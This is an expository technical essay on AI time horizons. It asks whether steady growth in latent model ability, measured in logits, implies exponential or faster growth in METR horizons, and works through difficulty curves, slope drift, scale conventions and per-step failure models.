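# Whether steady growth in AI ability means exponential or faster growth in time horizons

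## Ability, difficulty and the time horizon

The time horizon of an AI model is the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take such a person two hours. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025 and found that the horizons of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Forecasters have relied on it heavily since then because they can extend the trend to estimate when horizons will reach a week, a month or a year.

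It is less clear that the trend will stay exponential. Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, meaning that their doubling time has been roughly constant, while statistical estimates of the models' underlying ability have risen roughly in a straight line. How these two trends are related depends on how much harder tasks become for AI as they get longer. If each doubling of length adds less difficulty than the one before, the same steady gain in ability will make horizons grow faster than exponentially.

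### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Percentages are an awkward ruler for ability. A model that succeeds 50% of the time can gain ten points, but a model at 98% cannot, however much it improves. Statisticians therefore often convert a probability of success p into its logit, the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

At a 50% success rate, the odds are even and the logit is 0. A success rate of 73% is about 1 logit, and 88% is about 2. The scale is symmetrical, so 27% is about −1 and 12% is about −2. Each increase of one logit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

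The simplest use of this scale is the one-parameter model, also known as the Rasch model after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. It gives each test-taker one number for ability and each task one number for difficulty, and takes the difference:

logit(success) = ability − difficulty

Suppose an AI has an ability of 3 and attempts tasks with difficulties of 1, 3 and 5. The formula predicts success rates of 88%, 50% and 12%. If its ability rises to 4, the predictions become 95%, 73% and 27%. The gains in percentage points differ (7, 23 and 15), but the gain on every task is one logit. If ability rises in a straight line over time, new models gain the same number of logits on any given task each year.

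Nobody observes these numbers directly, so statisticians call ability "latent". The Rasch model belongs to item response theory. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe this body of techniques as learning respondents' ability and items' difficulty jointly from the record of which respondents succeeded on which items. The formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would change no prediction. The zero of the scale is therefore arbitrary.

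Such a scale may not measure capability itself. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that any claim about the size of an improvement needs an interval scale, on which each unit represents the same amount of "how much better", as with degrees Celsius. He argues that no existing measure of AI capability provides one. If the Rasch model fits the data, each unit on the logit scale represents the same proportional change in the odds of success on a task. But linear growth on that scale need not mean linear growth in usefulness, or in anything else one might care about.

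### How METR measures a horizon

METR's researchers wanted a single measure that could cover models as far apart as GPT-2, from 2019, and the frontier models of 2025. Ordinary benchmarks cannot do this, because most contain tasks of similar difficulty and the best models soon solve nearly all of them. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people from about a second to 30 hours. One of the shortest is identifying which of four files is a shell script. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, by working out the rules from examples, takes people 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing financial trades by writing custom graphics-processor code takes eight hours.

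The researchers then timed skilled professionals, who had about five years of relevant experience on average, in more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which a few very slow attempts affect less than they would an ordinary average. The researchers excluded failed attempts, partly because some people gave up out of boredom or lacked the particular expertise, and such failures are weak evidence of how hard the task is for an AI. For 21 tasks without usable timings, the researchers estimated the human time themselves.

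Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, with tools for writing and running code on all but the shortest tasks, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. For each model separately, Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped logistic curve of success against the logarithm of human time. With logarithms to base 2, the formula is

logit(success) = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and h and β are the values that best fit the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%, so h is the time horizon. The slope, β, is the number of logits by which the predicted success rate falls each time task length doubles.

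The paper's figures allow a rough estimate of the slope. Horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter than horizons at 50%. A success rate of 80% is about 1.4 logits, and a factor of four to six is 2 to 2.6 doublings, so the log-odds of success fell by about 0.5 to 0.7 logits with each doubling of task length. This slope is gentle enough that a model with a one-hour horizon at 50% would still succeed on about a fifth to a quarter of four-hour tasks.

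Finally, the researchers plotted the logarithm of each frontier model's horizon against its release date and drew a straight line through the points. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, which they added in a revision of the paper, had one of 110 minutes. The line gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. When METR re-estimated horizons on a larger set of tasks in January 2026, the doubling time for 2019 to 2025 was 196 days.

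METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* addresses two common misreadings. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, rather than how long the AI works, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An AI with that horizon succeeds on average about half the time on two-hour tasks, but its chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower because tasks of the same length can differ widely in difficulty. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

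### What the fit assumes about difficulty

METR's formula resembles the Rasch model, as Appendix C.4 of the paper describes. Item response theory normally estimates the difficulty of each task from the results. Kwa and colleagues instead define difficulty as the logarithm of human time, so they only have to estimate the models' parameters. A model's ability is then the logarithm of its horizon, because a model has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task exactly when its ability equals the task's difficulty.

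This makes the result easy to interpret, because ability is measured in minutes and hours. It also assumes that difficulty for AI is linear in the logarithm of human time, as Nguyen and Fithian state explicitly. Under this assumption, going from one-minute to two-minute tasks adds as much difficulty as going from one-month to two-month tasks. Kwa and colleagues did not derive this from a theory of how AI models solve problems. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical puzzles, calls the logistic curve a convenient functional form and does not interpret it causally.

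Kwa and colleagues still differ from the Rasch model in one technical way, by giving each AI its own slope instead of using one slope for all. When METR (2026) later compared several ways of fitting the curve, a single slope shared by all AIs gave the best predictions on tasks left out of the fit. With a shared slope β, the formula is exactly a Rasch model, in which ability is β log₂ h and difficulty is β log₂ t.

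METR's method doesn't create the exponential trend. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, release dates aren't used to fit the curves, so the steady doubling is a finding about the data. The definition of the horizon doesn't assume linearity either. The horizon is the human time at which a model's average success rate falls to 50%, and that point exists for any steadily falling success curve. The linearity assumption affects how well the fit locates the point when there are few tasks near it.

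The assumption matters most when converting ability into a time horizon. If difficulty is linear in log human time, ability rises linearly exactly when the horizon grows exponentially. Otherwise, one can happen without the other. The difficulty–duration curve, D(x), gives the average difficulty of tasks for AI as a function of x, the base-2 logarithm of their human time. METR's fit treats D(x) as a straight line, but the curve could also flatten or steepen as tasks get longer.

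### Kinds of growth

The doubling time is the calendar time the horizon takes to double. Growth is exponential if the doubling time stays constant, superexponential if it shrinks and subexponential if it lengthens. A change from a seven-month doubling time to a steady four-month one is therefore an acceleration, but growth after the change is still exponential.

Superexponential growth reaches infinity at a definite date (a finite-time singularity) only if the doubling times shrink quickly enough. The examples below all start from a doubling time of seven months.

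| Kind of growth | First four doubling times, in months | Horizon in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Subexponential | 7, 7.7, 8.5, 9.3 | Finite at every date |
| Exponential | 7, 7, 7, 7 | Finite at every date |
| Superexponential, no singularity | 7, 6.4, 5.8, 5.4 | Finite at every date |
| Superexponential, with a singularity | 7, 6.3, 5.7, 5.1 | Infinite after 70 months |

In the last row, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months. In the row above it, the doubling times are 70 months divided by 10, 11, 12 and so on. These also shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their sum to stay finite, so the horizon keeps accelerating but never becomes infinite. The two sequences are hard to tell apart at first, since ten doublings take about 46 months in the last row and 50 in the row above.

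Kwa and colleagues considered both kinds of curve. In a hyperbolic curve, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. In a double exponential, the logarithm of the horizon grows exponentially, so growth keeps speeding up but the horizon is finite at every date. They found that the hyperbolic curve fitted the data from 2019 to 2025 poorly. The double exponential includes ordinary exponential growth as a limiting case, and with only 12 frontier models, they thought its extra parameters were more likely to overfit the data than to improve predictions.

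An infinite 50% horizon has a sensible meaning beyond the algebra. An AI would have one if it could do at least half of the tasks that expert humans can do, at every length, and it would not need to be all-powerful. Kwa and colleagues accept that if anyone builds such a system, the long-run trend must have been faster than exponential. This does not settle when the acceleration would start, or how strong it would be before such a system existed.

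### The question and its stakes

Whether steady growth in ability means exponential or faster growth in horizons depends on how ability changes over time, A(t), and how difficulty rises with task length, D(x). At any date, the horizon is the task length at which D(x) = A(t). Linear growth in A(t) alone therefore doesn't determine how the horizon grows, and an accelerating horizon could come from faster gains in ability, a flattening D(x) curve, or both.

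Forecasts depend heavily on whether the time horizon grows exponentially or faster. Kwa and colleagues use the example of o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes. Reaching one month of work, or 167 hours, would take about eight doublings, which is 4.8 years at 218 days each. If the true horizon were only half as long, this would take 0.6 years longer, but if the doubling time were twice as long, it would take another 4.8 years. If each doubling instead took 10% less time than the last, the same eight doublings would take only 3.4 years, and the difference from the constant-doubling forecast would be larger for longer tasks.

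Prominent forecasts already differed on this point in 2025. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the original result, assumed that the time horizon would keep doubling every seven months. It predicted that in under five years AI agents would complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. A month later, AI 2027 laid out a detailed scenario of rapid progress towards superhuman AI. In the forecast behind it, *Timelines Forecast* (2025), Lifland put the probability of superexponential growth at 45% and Jurkovic put it at 40%, and each thought exponential growth about as likely. They reasoned that skill at long tasks transfers easily between task lengths, so extending the time horizon from one month to two should take less progress than extending it from one hour to two.

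Researchers still disagree about whether growth is exponential or faster, though the original estimates have changed. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview recorded in September 2025, David Rein, a co-author of METR's paper, guessed with low confidence that growth would be exponential, on a faster, four-month trend. By August 2026, in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland had raised his probability of superexponential growth to about 90%, although he now measures growth against training inputs instead of calendar time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the doubling time was about 3.6 months and that the longest horizons of public models were up to 27 hours.

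## Deriving horizon growth from an ability trend

How fast the time horizon grows depends on how much ability the leading models gain each year and how much difficulty each doubling of task length adds. Dividing the added difficulty by the yearly gain gives the doubling time in years. Whether the doubling time shrinks, holds steady or lengthens depends on how these two rates change.

### The general formula

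Let τ be the calendar date in years, since t already stands for task time in METR's formula, and let a(τ) be the ability of the leading models at that date. As before, x is the base-2 logarithm of human time and D(x) is the difficulty–duration curve. Both a and D are in logits, and they are equal at the 50% horizon:

D(x) = a(τ)

Nguyen and Fithian use this relation when they relax METR's assumption of a straight line. They fit one flexible curve, f, for all AIs and model the log-odds of success as α − βf(x), where α is the AI's ability and β is a slope that all AIs share. In the notation above, D(x) is βf(x). The chance of success is 50% where f(x) = α/β, so the log horizon is f⁻¹(α/β). If f(x) = x, the log horizon is α/β, as in METR's method.

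Suppose first that ability rises in a straight line, by g logits a year. The time the horizon takes to go from x to x + 1 is then

[D(x + 1) − D(x)] / g

This is the extra difficulty of tasks twice as long, divided by the yearly gain in ability. For an ability trend of any shape, differentiating both sides of D(x) = a(τ) with respect to the date gives

D′ × x′ = a′, so x′ = a′ / D′

The primes mark rates of change. Ability rises by a′ logits a year and difficulty rises by D′ logits per doubling of task length, so the horizon doubles x′ = a′/D′ times a year. The doubling time at any moment is the reciprocal, D′/a′ years.

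Differentiating again shows whether the pace itself is changing:

x″ = a″/D′ − a′²D″/D′³

Growth is superexponential when x″ is positive. As long as ability is rising and longer tasks are harder, a′ and D′ are positive, and the condition simplifies to

a″/a′² > D″/D′²

The left side measures how sharply the ability trend bends upwards, and the right side does the same for the difficulty curve. Growth is exponential if the two sides are equal and subexponential if the right side is larger.

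If ability grows linearly, a″ is zero, so the form of horizon growth depends only on how D curves. Horizons grow superexponentially if D flattens as tasks get longer, exponentially if D is straight, and subexponentially if D steepens.

The two bends can also cancel. If D(x) = x² and a(τ) = τ², then x = τ and the horizon doubles exactly once a year, although neither curve is straight. A constant doubling time therefore shows that the bends match, but not that the curves are straight.

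Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, argued in the reverse direction, inferring from linear growth in ability and exponential growth in horizons that difficulty must be linear in the logarithm of human time. The inference is valid, since any two of these statements imply the third, but the evidence for exponential horizons came from METR, whose fit already assumes that difficulty is linear in the logarithm of human time. METR's log horizons are therefore close to being ability estimates in other units. Nguyen and Fithian checked this by rescaling the abilities from their own fit. The rescaled abilities nearly matched METR's horizons (R² = 0.996), and did so more closely than the horizons from the same fit. Linear ability and exponential METR horizons are thus largely one observation, and establishing the shape of D takes separate evidence. Liu and colleagues also compared estimated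 difficulties with human times directly, and a straight line accounted for 81% of the variation.

### A worked example

Suppose the slope is 0.6 logits per doubling, in the middle of the range that METR's 50% and 80% horizons imply, and ability rises by 1.8 logits a year. The horizon then doubles 1.8 / 0.6 = 3 times a year, or once every four months. That is close to the doubling time of 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues estimated in November 2026. At the same slope, the original seven-month trend corresponds to a gain of only about one logit a year.

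Suppose the best model starts with a one-hour horizon. Four-hour tasks are two doublings longer, so its log-odds on them are −1.2 and it succeeds on 23%. A year later, the best model's ability is 1.8 logits higher, so it succeeds on 65% of four-hour tasks and its horizon is eight hours. After two years, its success rate on those tasks is 92% and its horizon is 64 hours. After three years, the horizon is 512 hours, or about three months of full-time work.

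In the example, an 80% success rate requires about 1.4 logits more ability than a 50% success rate, and ability rises by that much in about nine months. The 80% horizon therefore always equals the 50% horizon from nine months earlier. If D is straight, both horizons double every four months, and the 80% horizon stays at about a fifth of the 50% horizon. If D flattens, nine months of progress covers more doublings, so the ratio between the two horizons grows.

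Suppose that beyond eight hours each doubling of length adds only 0.3 logits of difficulty. The models still gain 1.8 logits a year, but the doubling time drops from four months to two once the horizon passes eight hours. Someone who saw only the horizon plot might conclude that AI research had sped up, even though the faster growth came entirely from the tasks. Growth would still be exponential on either side of the eight-hour mark. Nguyen and Fithian's estimate of D has a similar flatter stretch between two and 30 minutes.

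### How the shape of difficulty changes the result

The table below keeps ability growth at 1.8 logits a year and changes only D. Each case starts from a one-hour horizon, and x is the number of doublings above one hour. The first doubling adds 0.6 logits in every case, so it takes four months.

| Difficulty | D(x) | First four doubling times, in months | Horizon after 1, 2 and 3 years, in hours | Growth |
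|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of time | 3.17 × (2^(x/4) − 1) | 4, 4.8, 5.7, 6.7 | 6; 21; 53 | Subexponential |
| Linear in log time | 0.6x | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 8; 64; 512 | Exponential |
| Logarithm of log time | 6.3 × ln(1 + x/10) | 4, 3.7, 3.4, 3.1 | 10; 210; 12,200 | Superexponential, always finite |
| Bounded above | 6 × (1 − 0.9^x) | 4, 3.6, 3.2, 2.9 | 10; 415; 3.8 million | Infinite after 40 months |

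When a task's difficulty rises as a power of the time it takes a human, the horizon grows only as a power of ability. Here difficulty is proportional to the fourth root of that time, so the horizon is proportional to the fourth power of ability (measured from a suitable zero). If difficulty were directly proportional to time, steady growth in ability would add the same number of hours to the horizon every year.

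When difficulty rises with the logarithm of log time, the number of doublings grows exponentially. Kwa and colleagues considered this double exponential for the METR data. Each doubling is quicker than the last, but difficulty has no upper limit, so at any date some tasks are too long for the models.

In the bounded case, each doubling of the horizon adds 10% less difficulty than the one before. Some forecasts use a rule that implies this difficulty curve. All the doublings from one hour to infinity add a total of six logits. Ability rises by six logits in three years and four months, so the horizon goes from one hour to infinity in that time.

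If ability rises steadily, the horizon becomes infinite at a definite date only if D has a ceiling. If D instead rises with the square root of x, it keeps getting flatter but has no ceiling. The number of doublings then grows with the square of ability, so the horizon stays finite at every date.

Kwa and colleagues accept the argument that a sufficiently general AI would have an infinite horizon. Such a system's ability is at least D(x) at every task length x. If its ability is also a finite number on the same logit scale as difficulty, D must have a ceiling. But that ceiling could be very high, and D could be straight up to tasks of a month or a year before it bends.

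In the last three rows of the table, the horizons after one year are all between eight and about ten hours. After three years, they range from three months of work to many centuries. A bend too slight to notice over a few doublings can have the largest effect on a forecast that spans twenty doublings.

### What a constant doubling time requires

A straight line in ability leads to a constant doubling time if these conditions also hold:

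- Every model has the same slope, so that a gain in ability adds the same number of logits at every task length.
- D is a straight line over the range of lengths that the horizon crosses.
- The tasks, and the people whose times define their length, are comparable at every length and do not change over the period.

If any of them fails, the doubling time stays constant only by coincidence, as when one bend cancels another.

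The condition on D applies only to task lengths that the horizon passes through. METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, so a straight D up to that length supports an exponential trend only that far. It doesn't show what happens between a week and a year. Nguyen and Fithian see no prior reason for longer tasks to continue the pattern, and think D could be unusually flat or unusually steep. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, also treated average difficulty as linear in log human time, but warned that there was "no guarantee" of this. He saw little curvature when he checked. His doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1) applies only to the version of his model in which ability is also linear, because the other versions have no single doubling time.

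It is difficult to guarantee that tasks are comparable. D(x) is an average over the tasks of length x in a test. If the long tasks happen to be tidier or more familiar to the models than the short ones, D will look flatter than it would for a more even selection. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the choice of tasks, of which there are only about 230, is the largest source of uncertainty in the results. This uncertainty is often a factor of two in either direction for a model's horizon, or one doubling, which takes four months in the worked example.

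The choice of which people to time matters less if it changes every task length by the same factor. On a handful of real issues in METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. Measuring tasks in maintainers' time would therefore make horizons much shorter. But dividing every human time by the same number only shifts x and does not change the doubling time.

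A factor that varies with task length changes the trend. Kwa and colleagues encountered this when they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with annotators' estimates of how long an engineer would need. The horizon doubled in about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The annotators had underestimated the times for the easiest tasks most, compared with how long contractors took. This made the weaker models' horizons too short, so later models appeared to have improved faster than they had.

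Tasks of equal length also differ in difficulty, and this spread affects horizons other than 50%. Moss estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for an AI as a typical task 4.7 times longer. In his model, the spread doesn't change the 50% horizon, since hard and easy tasks balance there, but it makes the 80% horizon roughly ten times shorter than it would be if every task had the average difficulty for its length. The 80% horizon still has the same doubling time as the 50% horizon if the spread is the same at all lengths, but it grows more slowly if longer tasks vary more.

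### When the slope drifts

METR's standard method gives each model its own slope, so it allows the slope to change from one generation of models to the next. For a single model,

logit(success) = α − βx

If x is the number of doublings in task length above one minute, α is the model's log-odds of success on one-minute tasks and β is the drop in log-odds with each doubling. The odds are even at x = α/β, which is the base-2 logarithm of the horizon in minutes. When α grows linearly over time, the log horizon also grows linearly if β is constant, but it can curve if β changes.

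A linear rise in α can produce exponential, superexponential or subexponential horizon growth, depending on whether the slope β stays constant, falls or rises. A model with α = 3.6 and β = 0.6 has a horizon of 2⁶ = 64 minutes. If α rises by 1.8 a year, it reaches 9 after three years. With a constant slope, the horizon is then 2¹⁵ minutes, or about 550 hours. If the slope falls by 0.05 a year, it reaches 0.45 and the horizon is about 17,500 hours. If the slope rises by 0.05 a year, it reaches 0.75 and the horizon is 68 hours.

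If the slope β falls steadily, the horizon becomes infinite when β reaches zero, which would take 12 years in this example. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, an online analysis of METR's fits, points out that a zero slope would mean reliability no longer fell as tasks got longer, and calls this probably unrealistic. A steadily falling slope could still speed up horizon growth for years before reaching zero.

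Different slopes also mean that ability is no longer a single number. In the example with the falling slope, models gain 1.8 logits a year on one-minute tasks but about 2.2 on eight-hour tasks. It can even be unclear which of two test-takers is better. In METR's fits, GPT-5 was more reliable than the human test-takers on tasks of up to about four and a half hours but less reliable on longer ones, because the humans' success rate fell more slowly with length.

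Whether slopes are really drifting is disputed. The same analysis reports fitted slopes of 0.58 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 0.40 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.38 for METR's human test-takers. With α fixed at 4, a slope of 0.58 gives a horizon of two hours and a slope of 0.40 gives one of 17 hours. Opus 4.5 had a slightly lower α than earlier models, which offset part of this effect, and its measured horizon was just under five hours. The analysis finds a noisy trend towards gentler slopes over time, with an R² of about 0.3. A commenter listed the ratio of 50% to 80% horizons, which depends only on the slope, for 12 OpenAI models. The ratios ranged from 3.5 to 6.8 with no consistent direction. The author replied that a regression on METR's own slope estimates was statistically significant for OpenAI's models, but conceded that the trend across all companies was significant only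 with Opus 4.5 included.

METR gives reasons to distrust the individual slopes. The models it tests occasionally fail very easy tasks. The logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so they make the fitted slope gentler, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change only improved its record. Giving all models one slope lowers the same horizon to a little over eight hours. Since a shared slope also gave METR's best predictions on tasks left out of the fit, a constant slope is the better working assumption. The shared slope could predict better partly because the separate estimates are noisy, so this result doesn't rule out a slow drift in the slope.

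A drift in the fitted slopes might also come from a curved D. If D flattens for long tasks, a straight line fitted to a strong model's results will tend to be gentler than one fitted to a weak model's, even if all the models respond to difficulty in the same way. But a curved D puts the bend at the same task lengths for every model, so it helps to fit one shared curve, as Nguyen and Fithian did, instead of a separate one for each AI.

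### What is convention and what is fact

Ability and difficulty are latent, so their scale is partly a matter of choice. Suppose ability rises linearly with calendar time, a = τ, and difficulty rises with the square root of log task length, D = √x. Progress is then steady, and each doubling of task length adds less difficulty than the last. Squaring every ability and difficulty makes ability τ², which accelerates, and difficulty x, so each doubling adds the same difficulty. The log horizon is x = τ² in both cases, so the horizon plot is the same.

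Forecasters make this choice, sometimes without saying so. Moss kept D straight and tried several shapes for the ability trend, including a quadratic one. He could have gotten the same horizons by keeping ability straight and bending D. If horizons are the only evidence, a dispute over whether "AI is accelerating" or "longer tasks are getting easier" may therefore be partly about labels.

Rescaling ability and difficulty together does not affect whether the condition for superexponential growth holds. Applying any smooth, increasing function φ to both a and D divides each side of the condition by φ′ and then adds φ″/φ′². Ability and difficulty are equal at the horizon, so φ′ and φ″/φ′² have the same values on both sides. The size and sign of each side can change, but the larger side remains larger.

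Success rates away from the horizon remove most of the freedom to rescale ability and difficulty. In the Rasch model, an AI with an ability of 2 has log-odds of 1 on a task with a difficulty of 1, so it succeeds 73% of the time. Squaring both numbers gives log-odds of 4 − 1 = 3 and a success rate of 95%. An experimenter can tell these rates apart by running the task many times. Nguyen and Fithian, as well as Liu and colleagues, note that once the logistic formula is fixed, the only changes that preserve its predictions are moving the zero point and changing the unit. Using logits also fixes the unit.

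Given the logistic form, data could contradict the claim that "each doubling gets easier". The claim means that a model's odds of success fall by a smaller factor between one-month and two-month tasks than between one-hour and two-hour tasks. Linear growth in ability is also a claim about odds.

The scale also affects conclusions about gaps between models. Suppose two models have abilities of 5 and 7 logits relative to one-hour tasks. Their success rates on those tasks are 99.3% and 99.9%, which for many purposes is no difference. But at 0.6 logits per doubling of the horizon, the better model's horizon is ten times longer.

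*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares developers whose spending on training grows exponentially with developers whose spending is constant, while both benefit from better chips and algorithms. On any measure with an upper limit, such as accuracy on a fixed test, the gap between the two groups eventually shrinks to nothing. For measures without a limit, the paper proves that, under mild conditions, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. It classifies the time horizon as a measure on which the gap doesn't close.

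Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the choice with two software engineers. One has to check an AI's code every few hours and wants fewer errors between checks. The other wants the AI to take on the longest task it can complete with tolerable errors. The same improvement in models is worth less and less to the first engineer but keeps its value for the second. They observe that researchers often pick a metric because it ranks models correctly, but a correct ranking doesn't make the distances between models on that metric meaningful.

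### Whether ability has meaningful intervals at all

In August 2026, Lewis went further, arguing that existing measures can rank models but that none is an interval scale. He thinks the apparently equal intervals in item response theory come from the S-shaped curve that the statistician assumes. Another curve might fit about as well but space the models differently. Even if a test fit the Rasch model perfectly, its intervals would measure the odds of passing the test, which may be related to capability in many different ways.

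METR's comparison of curves supports part of this. One alternative METR tried, the Weibull curve used in the study of survival times, predicted held-out results about as well as most of the logistic versions. On the logit scale, going from 1% to 10% success is as large a gain as going from 90% to 99%, at 2.4 units each. On the scale that makes a Weibull curve straight, the first gain is only 0.7 units, while the second is still about 2.4. An ability trend could be straight on one of these scales and slightly curved on the other.

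Lewis doesn't think that measuring the time horizon in minutes avoids the problem. METR estimated the horizon at 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would have been a larger advance than everything in AI up to Opus 4.5, which he finds absurd. He suggests that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with how difficult it is for them, so exponential growth in horizons would partly reflect that relationship. If difficulty for AI tracks difficulty for people, this would also be a reason to expect D to be straight.

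Most of the derivation holds despite the objection. Horizons are measured in human time and their doubling times in calendar time, so neither requires an ability scale. The comparison between the two bends has the same result on every scale, as does whether the horizon reaches infinity. How much of an acceleration to attribute to ability and how much to D does depend on the logistic form, though a different curve could shift that division only modestly if the curves nearly agree over the success rates that matter. But we can't conclude that models are becoming "smarter" at a constant rate because they gain logits at a constant rate.

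The objection is stronger against forecasts, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another, and extending the straight line assumes that its scale is the right one. Logits are easier to justify if something outside the tests, possibly training compute, also makes them rise in a straight line. In a simplified model that Fogelson and colleagues describe, the logarithm of one over the error rate, which is almost the same as the logit when the error rate is small, rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. They also cite the Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates ability from many benchmarks and correlates strongly with the logarithm of training compute. If effective compute keeps growing exponentially, its logarithm rises linearly, and ability in logits should do roughly the same. If the growth of compute slows, this reason for expecting a straight line no longer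 applies.

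## Deriving it from the chance of failing at each step

So far the shape of the difficulty–duration curve, D, has been an assumption. A simple model of how tasks fail gives a reason for D to be straight. Suppose a task has k steps and an AI gets each step right with probability q. If errors are independent and a single error ruins the task, the AI succeeds with probability q^k. Its success rate falls to 50% when the number of steps is

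k = ln(0.5) / ln(q)

An AI that gets 90% of steps right has a horizon of just under seven steps. At 99% the horizon is about 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is about 693.

### From reliable steps to long horizons

The success rate on a single step also has a logit. At 99% reliability, the odds of getting a step right are 99 to 1. Adding 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) to the logit doubles the odds to 198 to 1. This cuts the error rate from 1% to about 0.5% and raises the horizon from 69 steps to 138. The same gain lengthens the horizon less when reliability is low. Going from 50% to 67% per step also doubles the odds, but it raises the horizon only from one step to 1.7.

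A steady rise in the per-step logit therefore gives exponential growth in the horizon once steps are reliable. The horizon doubles every seven months if the logit rises by about 1.2 a year, and every 3.6 months if it rises by about 2.3 a year.

The same arithmetic shows why D might be straight. An AI needs a per-step logit of about ln(k) + 0.37 to have a 50% chance of completing a k-step task. Doubling the number of steps raises the required logit by 0.693, whether the task grows from 50 steps to 100 or from 5,000 to 10,000.

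Per-step logits differ slightly from the whole-task logits of the Rasch model. Halving the error rate per step raises a success rate of 90% to 95%, a gain of 0.7 logits, but it raises 10% to 32%, a gain of 1.4. The step model fits exactly on another scale, the one that makes a Weibull curve straight. Since −ln(p) = k × (−ln q), taking logarithms again gives

ln(−ln p) = ln(k) + ln(−ln q)

The first term depends only on the task and the second only on the AI, so difficulty on this scale is exactly the logarithm of the number of steps.

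If q itself rose in a straight line, the horizon would grow hyperbolically, because each halving of the error rate would take half as long as the one before. Suppose q starts at 90% and gains two percentage points a year. The horizon starts at 6.6 steps, rises to 8.3, 11, 17 and 34 over the next four years, and becomes infinite after five years, when q reaches 100%. Kwa and colleagues found that a hyperbolic curve fits METR's data poorly. It would also be odd for q to rise in a straight line, because the last percentage point of errors would have to disappear as quickly as any other.

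*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the same relation and uses it to explain why progress can look slow on tests of single steps. For the horizon to double four times, starting from one step, accuracy per step has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and then 96%. Each gain in accuracy is smaller than the last, but each doubles the length of task the model can finish.

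### Steps and human time

METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, so the step model also requires assuming that the number of steps is proportional to that time and that steps are equally hard on average in short and long tasks. If a step takes a person one minute, a horizon of 69 steps is 69 minutes. The length of a step doesn't affect the doubling time.

Exponential growth also follows from a weaker assumption. If the number of steps grew only as the square root of human time, each doubling in steps would correspond to two doublings in time, so the horizon would still grow exponentially but double twice as often. D bends only if the relationship between steps and time changes as tasks get longer, or if the steps themselves become easier or harder.

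A task's length here is the number of steps it requires, not the number an AI takes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so the number of steps an AI takes partly reflects its mistakes.

Steps may not be equally hard. The essay *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* compares METR's three-second shell-script question with its eight-hour graphics-processor task. The eight-hour task has many more steps, and they are also much harder. The time horizon therefore depends on both an AI's consistency over many steps and its ability to do difficult ones, but q^k describes only consistency.

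The probability q could instead represent the share of step types that an AI knows how to do, rather than random slips. If a task's k steps are drawn at random from a large pool, the probability that the AI can do all of them is then q^k, and trying again won't help if it can't. METR's data suggest that many failures are of this kind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that a model's attempts at the same task all had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts were independent.

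### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, removed the need to decide what counts as a step. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed that an AI has a constant hazard rate. For each minute a person would need, it runs the same risk of a fatal error, however far into the task it is. With a hazard rate of λ, the chance of completing a task of length t is

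S(t) = e^(−λt)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon is the AI's half-life, ln(2)/λ. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an AI with a one-day horizon has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task but only a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

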